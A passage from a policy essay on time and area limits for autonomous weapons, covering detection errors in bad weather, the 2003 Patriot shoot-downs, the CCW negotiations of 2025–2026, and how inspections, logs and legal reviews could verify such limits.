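| Mixed weather, set 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
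| Mixed weather, set 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Mixed weather, set 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

About 25 of every 100 detections by the clear-weather model were wrong in clear weather, compared with 84 in the hardest mixed weather. If a weapon's software behaved like this, a drone launched in clear weather could become dangerous when a snowstorm arrived an hour later. A five-minute limit on the mission would probably prevent that, but it would not help if it was already snowing at launch.

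The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. The city was artificial, the training sets were small, and the team deliberately trained each model on a narrow range of weather. The snow model, whose training images also contained low levels of other weather, did better than the clear-weather model on all three mixed sets. A military developer would presumably use more varied images. Many of the wrong detections, such as a tree labelled as a building, would also be harmless in a weapon.

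A weapon might also detect that conditions had changed and stop attacking. Ngu and colleagues added rules that discard suspicious detections, for instance when a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. On the hardest set, this raised the clear-weather model's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 while barely reducing the number of real objects it found. Nearly half of the remaining detections were still wrong.

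Such checks also take time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which uses search-and-rescue drones as its example, argues that judging detection tools only by their accuracy ignores how long they take to reach a decision. A drone flying at 50 metres per second travels 500 metres during a ten-second check. If it can identify a target and dive faster than that, the warning would come too late unless the weapon waited for the check to finish before every attack.

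### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three people. A Patriot battery stays in one place, its radar picture is only seconds old, and its crew decides whether to fire within a minute or two. Recent information about a limited area was therefore not enough to prevent these attacks.

The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado. A Patriot missile destroyed it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the jet about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, though at an ordinary cruising speed it would be closer to two.

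The battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British minister told Parliament that several faults had contributed, as Hansard (2004) records:

- The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed.
- The Patriot's software used very broad criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile.
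- The rules on when the crew could fire were not strict enough to protect friendly aircraft.

The Tornado's crew apparently did not know about the failure, because the equipment seemed to be working normally, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose identification equipment worked. The Patriot crew did not know this, and would have been more likely to override the computer if it had.

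All of these errors existed before the Tornado appeared on the radar, so they belong to p₀ in the formula. None arose because the crew's information had gone out of date. Giving the crew ten seconds instead of a minute would not have removed any of them, and the crew would have had less time to notice that something was wrong.

About a week and a half later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported. This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and found that such errors were likely because friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions near some 60 Patriot units in 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles.

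Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But of the eleven targets in the board's account, nine were missiles and two were friendly jets, so almost one in five was wrong. When real targets are rare, even a very small chance of a false match makes a large share of attacks wrong, as with the drone in a town full of look-alike vehicles.

A time limit reduces how many chances a weapon has to make a mistake, even if it doesn't change the chance of a mistake each time. Each engagement took only moments, but the batteries were on watch for weeks. If they had been ready to fire for only one hour a day, far fewer friendly jets would have crossed their radar while they could fire. A missile defence cannot easily use such a limit, because the enemy does not announce when it will attack.

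The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment and communications, more control for operators, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors limit area, much as a no-strike zone does. The board did not propose faster decisions. It found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach better suited to a mass missile attack than to the war they were fighting.

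Patriot is imperfect evidence about autonomous weapons, because people supervised it. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but linked this to its communications equipment, so the phrase probably means it was operating without contact with other units. CNAS (2017) described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures, and the board found that it often had too little data to identify them exactly. People have also made similar mistakes without Patriot's software. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy one. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, according to New Lines Magazine. But an unsupervised weapon would have lacked the one safeguard that might have saved the Tornado, a crew that could overrule the computer if it had the right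 information.

### Why robotaxis are an easier case

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a geofence can make software dependable. Waymo's cars carry passengers in several American cities, but only within areas the company has mapped. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles of driverless travel. It sorted crashes into eleven types and compared each with a rate for human drivers, based on police reports and state mileage figures. The cars had 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

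Newer figures published by Waymo itself cover about 271 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. A count that small is sensitive to chance, but even a pessimistic estimate would leave a reduction of about 85%.

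Conditions on the streets inside the geofence for Waymo's driverless cars change constantly. Children run into the road and lorries double-park all day, and the cars operate for hours at a time. They cope because Waymo has driven the same streets millions of times and prepared the software for the kinds of change that happen there. The geofence helps by keeping the cars in a familiar place. An army that draws a small boundary around a village it has never studied lacks the experience that makes a geofence useful.

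Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, so their record does not show how they would do elsewhere. Several other differences make the road an easier case than a battlefield:

- A car has to avoid everyone. It brakes for a soldier and a civilian alike, whereas a weapon has to tell them apart.
- Few people try to deceive a car, whereas an enemy will try to deceive a weapon. In research cited in the ICRC's 2019 report, small stickers were enough to make image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
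- Waymo learns about its crashes and can correct the software. An army may never find out what a drone hit behind enemy lines.
- The map of a city stays mostly valid for months, while shelling can change a street overnight.

A drone can usually hold its fire when its software cannot reliably interpret its surroundings, whereas a car in the same position cannot simply stop on a motorway without endangering the people behind it. Designers could set a very high threshold for attacking and accept that the drone will miss many real targets. How much safer this makes the drone depends on whether its software detects when it is misreading a scene, and the tests in bad weather suggest that it often does not.

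### Limiting the harm without predicting each strike

A supporter of the limits could accept all of this and still defend them because they cap the damage a weapon can do. Even if nobody can predict each strike, people can know in advance that a drone with one small warhead, searching a small area for ten minutes, can do only limited damage.

This is a good policy argument, because a cap limits the number of attacks even if the user has badly misjudged p₀ or the weapons' errors are correlated.

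The argument is weaker as a claim about the law, which applies to each attack and not only to the total. Suppose two commanders each release five drones against five radars. Each of the first commander's radars is near a guard's hut where one civilian may be working. Four of the second commander's radars stand alone, but the fifth is next to a house with five civilians inside. In both cases the worst possible total is five civilian deaths.

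The first commander can judge the attacks without knowing the order in which the drones will strike. If destroying one radar is important enough to justify the risk to one civilian, each of the five attacks is proportionate. The second commander has to ask whether destroying the fifth radar justifies killing five people. If it does not, that attack is unlawful, even though the other four harm no civilians. Some states would weigh the military advantage of the whole operation, which gives the second commander more latitude, but only if the strikes are really parts of one operation.

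A limit on harm also cannot satisfy the principle of distinction. If half of the vehicles that match the target profile are civilian, a drone limited to one strike is still as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one. The ICRC has argued that combatants must remain able to make the judgements that the law requires in each context, and a fixed maximum cannot replace those judgements.

The argument holds where every strike the weapon could make would be lawful by itself, because the user then does not need to know which one will happen. A navy might search a small area of open sea where it has identified every ship, using a target profile that matches only enemy warships. It cannot predict which warship the weapon will hit or when, but this uncertainty harms no civilians. The same could be true for an hour in a surveyed stretch of desert. In a town, however, a drone limited to one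 strike might hit an isolated army truck or one parked outside a school. A commander who cannot tell which truck it will hit has no basis for judging the attack, even if the warhead is small.

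## How states have written the limits into directives and draft rules

No treaty sets a specific limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets or how large an area it may cover. United States military policy mentions both time and area, as do the drafts of a common text that states have worked on for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but none of these documents gives a figure.

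### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, testing must show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar rule for timeframe but not for geographic area.

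The limit is therefore whatever the commander intends. If a commander wants an anti-radar drone to search 14,650 square kilometres for eight hours, roughly the Harpy flight worked out earlier, a drone that does so meets the requirement. A drone told to search for ten minutes fails it by searching for eleven. The rule makes the weapon more reliable, but it does not ensure that the commander can predict what the weapon will hit.

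Other parts of the directive require commanders to use the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but neither requirement sets a maximum time or area of use.

If the enemy jams the link, the drone cannot get operator input and has to end the engagement, which is the safer result. The meaning of "engagement" is less clear. If it meant only the final dive, the drone could search for hours before the rule applied. The mention of a geographic area suggests a broader reading, since a ten-second dive would have little need for a geographic limit.

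### From the 2023 report to the draft of December 2025

The GGE agreed in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later that year, the CCW's member states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it.

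The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 sets the limits in two places, one of which is paragraph III.7.B. Under that paragraph, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale includes the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. The draft thus treats duration and area as parts of scale, whereas the ICRC treats all three as separate limits.

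Under paragraph III.7.E, states should keep the weapon's operation within "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects". This partly repeats the limit on geographical scope but is more direct, because states should set a boundary every time. Under III.7.B, an army could argue that it controls a weapon's effects well enough without one.

### What the verbs do

The force of each clause in the December draft depends on a few words.

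| Wording | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "It is prohibited" | Using a weapon whose effects in attack the user cannot anticipate and limit, as IHL requires | A ban |
| "must" | Having internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations | A duty |
| "should" | Ensuring human judgement and control | A recommendation |
| "including by" | Limiting duration, area and the number of engagements | One way of following a recommendation |

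In III.7.B, the draft recommends that people be able to anticipate and control the effects, and gives the limits as a way to achieve this, so it creates no duty to set them. A military that sets no time limit could argue that a supervisor watches live video and can stop the weapon, which would be reasonable for a ship's defensive gun. Another could argue that its drone needs no time limit because it attacks only radars, but that argument is weaker near a town.

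Replacing "should" with "must" would solve only part of the problem. If states had to limit the duration of every operation, an army could comply by setting a limit of 30 days. A binding rule would also need a standard, for example that the weapon may search only for as long as the user can expect the assessment of the area to remain accurate.

The limits could still help show that a state has breached the ban. If an army releases a drone over a province for two days and cannot foresee what it will strike, the ban applies whatever verb III.7.B uses, and the long duration and large area would be evidence of a breach. But the ban covers only what IHL already prohibits, so states that disagree about IHL will also disagree about the ban.

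The December draft included a clause under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed it because delegations could not agree on the verb, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the meeting on 3 September 2026. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

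### Which limits survived in September 2026

The chair circulated a new draft in June, put it into a draft final report in July and suggested further changes in August. The group's last session began on 31 August. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the 128 member states reached consensus during the night of Friday, 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day. The meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) now lists the text as the group's final report.

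The transcripts of the last two days do not contain the adopted clause on limits, but the chair and several states described the provisions around it. Their descriptions and an August paper by the ICRC show fairly well what happened to each part of the December draft.

| December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Evidence from 3 and 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements (III.7.B) | Probably still included | A clause "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report" |
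| Defined perimeter (III.7.E) | Probably gone | No mention of its return |
| Military objects only (III.7.E) | Gone | No mention of its return |
| Weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters (III.7.C) | Still included | Still included, with "material" as the test |
| Ban on using weapons with effects the user cannot anticipate and limit (III.2) | Still included | Türkiye refers to the same paragraph as a "must" |
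| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL (III.4) | Still included | Removed on 3 September |

The chair said on 3 September that he had kept the language of the 2023 report and added "the necessary clarification to make it operational". The transcript omits the letter of the sub-paragraph he meant, but his remark best fits the clause on limits, since the 2023 report recommended limiting targets, duration and scope. The limits on duration and area were therefore probably kept. A limit on the number of engagements is less certain, because Digital Watch's summary of the 2023 report does not mention one. The chair may have added it as part of his clarification.

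The perimeter seems to have been removed earlier. The December draft had five measures for human control, but the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) refers to only four in the July draft. The paper also objects to the removal of the restriction on targets, which had been in the same clause as the perimeter.

Even the chair's account on 3 September may not match the final wording, because delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal session that evening and kept negotiating until late on Friday. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours (*States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Austria, which wanted a stronger text, later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental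 changes at the last minute.

The limits probably remained recommendations. On Friday afternoon Türkiye listed six paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph with the measures for human control was not among them. The list was not exhaustive, so this is weak evidence, but the December draft had used "should" for those measures.

The term for human control also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" by September. In the later wording, "human" no longer directly modifies "control". According to a UN transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise this control. Without that clarification, a state could argue that a software timer or geofence was sufficient control.

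### What the ICRC wanted to keep and add

In its August paper, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It urged states to keep the ban on weapons with effects their users cannot anticipate and limit, the detailed measures for human control, and the testing requirements. As it had in earlier papers, it also proposed that any future treaty add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

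The restriction on targets exists because a bus carrying soldiers, like the borrowed truck described earlier, may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC wrote that an earlier draft had already contained this restriction, and cited the December text among others. But that text said "military objects", which is vaguer than "military objectives by nature". An army could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object for as long as they are on board, so restoring the December wording would not be enough to achieve what the ICRC wants.

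The chair mentioned neither addition when he presented his revised draft on 3 September. Without the restriction on targets, the protection of civilians depends more on the limits on time and area, which are only recommendations.

### Which weapons the limits would cover

An officer might see a convoy of tanks on a road and send a drone to destroy it within six hours, leaving the drone to find the convoy again by itself. The draft's limits may not apply to this drone, because the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems when people have determined "the specific target or specific group of targets".

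Norway read this exception narrowly on 1 September, according to a UN transcript. In its reading, the exception would cover a convoy moving down a particular road, but not enemy vehicles in general or three chosen fighters in different parts of the battlefield. The chair later recorded a similar understanding, giving the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified. The drone sent after the convoy could therefore fall outside the text and its limits, even though it may search for six hours.

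Several states wanted the exception to depend on more than the choice of target. The United Kingdom proposed that people must also determine the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States proposed that they must determine its timing. Israel objected to an earlier version that referred to the "moment of engagement", arguing that people make the critical judgement when they choose the target. China warned that this version would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. It said that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know exactly when they will go off.

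Israel's argument is persuasive about what the drone will hit, but not about who will be nearby. The convoy is still a military target after five hours, but by then it may be parked in a village. If the drone falls outside the text, IHL still applies to the attack and the commander must consider that risk, but the text gives no guidance on how long the search may last.

Singapore pointed out that any such rule is limited by what a state can anticipate, because the state can set mission parameters but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy does.

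### Where states stand

Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said by August they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW members. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions. It also warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

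Russia holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or bans. He said human control was important, but that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. On this view, each army would decide how long its weapons could search for targets and would not have to justify those limits to other states.

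The United States also opposes new binding rules, but on different grounds. In 2025 it argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to spell out existing law and specific measures that help implement that law. In September 2026 it asked for a text that clearly separated legal principles from everything else.

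The specific measures the United States has in mind could include a limit on time or area, and its directive already refers to both. The disagreement is therefore more about who can enforce the limit. An American commander who ignores the directive answers to superiors in the same department. Under a treaty, other governments could also accuse the United States of a violation.

Many states were between these positions. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea broadly accepted the chair's text of 3 September, and France stressed that it was not a treaty. Switzerland called the text the minimum needed to move forward. China supported developing rules within the CCW but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next step.

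#### Türkiye's reading of the text

Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus but first put its own interpretation on record. According to a UN transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that:

- the text creates no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty
- paragraphs with "must" reflect existing obligations, and bind each state only as far as it has accepted them
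- references to control and human judgement do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon
- a weapon may perform functions autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand
- states do not have to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology

The second point matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed rules on attacks discussed earlier. Türkiye also declined to accept that the "must" paragraphs reflect customary law, which would bind it even without a treaty.

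Its reading of mission parameters is sensible for a drone that avoids a hill or chooses its route inside a fixed boundary. But a commander could authorise a search of "between one and nine hours" and let the software choose. The drone could then extend its search from one hour to nine while staying within parameters a person approved. A rule against weapons changing their own limits works only if the person sets those limits narrowly.

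### What the Review Conference decided

The September report recommended that states at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

More than 100 states at the conference favoured a treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or could accept one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Russia resisted tighter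 restrictions by drawing out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules.

After talks that lasted until early on 21 November, states agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument. The group may also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

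Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments are fair. The new mandate is to develop an instrument, which goes further than the 2023 mandate to formulate elements of one, but the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can also block them in 2028.

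Until then, the agreement adds no restrictions. If an army limits how long its weapons search for targets, it does so because of its own policy or its reading of IHL.

### What inspections, logs and legal reviews could show

Even a binding limit would be hard to enforce. If a treaty capped search windows at 60 minutes, an operator could reset a drone's timer from 60 to 540 after an inspection without changing how the drone looks. The search window is a number in a file, and there is good reason to change it before every mission. This makes it harder to verify than the number of submunitions in a shell, which an inspector can count.

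#### Inspections

Inspectors would learn more from examining the drone if it had a time limit that its operator could not raise. A small battery sets a rough limit, but it also reduces how far the drone can travel before it starts searching. Engineers could instead build the limit into the control software and let operators set only shorter times.

An inspector could then check the software by its hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the drone's software has the same hash as the approved version, nobody has changed the ceiling. The inspector doesn't need to read the source code, which partly answers Türkiye's concern about sharing it. But someone the other states trust must first have examined the approved version. The army could also install different software after the inspector leaves, and the CCW has no inspectors.

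#### Logs

A log can record what happened on a mission, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys the log it carries. The ground station can keep the mission file, which contains the search window, the geofence and the target profile as they were at launch.

After a bad strike, an army could alter the file that records the commander's orders. To make such changes detectable, it could send the file's hash to a neutral organisation before each launch. The hash would not reveal the plan, but an altered file would have a different hash. If a drone hit a bus, for example, the army could not pass off a nine-hour window as one hour. This works only if the army registers every mission and later hands over the original file. Investigators would still need the surveillance footage to judge what the commander knew, because the file shows only what the commander ordered.

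Outsiders would probably not see these records under the CCW text, because the December draft required only "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents. In September the chair said he had cut one of the last paragraphs, probably this provision, to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

#### Legal reviews

In a legal review, a state's lawyers examine whether its armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully. The December draft recommended that states conduct these reviews, and repeat them after any modification with a significant impact on targeting or on the weapon's expected effects. States could choose whether to exchange information about their review practices.

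It is unclear whether a longer search window counts as a modification. An operator who extends the window from ten minutes to nine hours leaves the software unchanged, but may alter the weapon's likely effects more than a new camera would. Reviewers could resolve this by approving a weapon only up to stated limits, such as one hour over open sea and five minutes over farmland. Exceeding those limits would require a new review.

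#### What outsiders can see

Outside investigators would have to rely mostly on what a weapon leaves behind.

| Limit | What the army's own auditors could check | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the assessment | Time stamps on surveillance footage | Almost nothing |
| Search window | Mission file and flight log | Time in the air, which may be much longer |
| Area where it may strike | Mission file | Where it exploded |
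| Area where it may fly | Flight log | Radar tracks |
| Number of attacks | Launch records and remaining weapons | Craters, debris and video |

A limit on the age of the assessment is the hardest for an outsider to check. Time in the air is much easier to observe, but a drone might circle for nine hours and have permission to strike for only ten minutes of that time. If states wanted a rule that others could check, they might have to limit the time between launch and strike, which would also forbid some harmless long flights.

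Outsiders can also prove a breach more easily than compliance. If a drone explodes 5 kilometres outside the area its army declared, either someone set the wrong boundary or the geofence failed. But an explosion inside the area doesn't prove compliance, because the drone may have had no boundary at all.

### Whether figures would be easier to check

If a rule caps the search window at 60 minutes, an auditor can identify a violation from a log that shows 90. If the rule requires only an "appropriate" duration, the auditor also has to know what the commander could see, how busy the area was and how urgent the attack was, and the commander can usually argue that 90 minutes was appropriate.

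The difference affects how many logs an auditor has to read. If a share f of missions break the rule and the auditor examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 5% of missions have search windows that are too long. The auditor can recognise all of these violations under a numerical cap but establish only half of them under a general standard, so f, the share of missions with an established violation, falls from 5% to 2.5%.

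| Logs examined | Chance of finding a violation, numerical cap | Chance, general standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% |

The general standard requires about twice as many logs for the same chance of success. This assumes that the army hands over all its logs and the auditor picks which ones to read. If the army chooses the sample, neither rule helps much.

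A numerical limit is easier to check, but no single number suits both a busy road and the open sea, and commanders might treat a 60-minute limit as permission to search for an hour anywhere. A treaty cap should therefore add to the duty to judge each attack, and staying below it should not give a commander a defence.

Each state could also set its own numerical limits for each weapon and type of terrain, based on its legal reviews, and require a written reason for exceeding them. Its auditors would have numbers to check, and it would not have to wait for a treaty. Directive 3000.09 could work much the same way if commanders recorded the intended time and area before every launch. Without that record, a commander whose drone struck a village after eight hours could claim to have planned for eight hours from the start.
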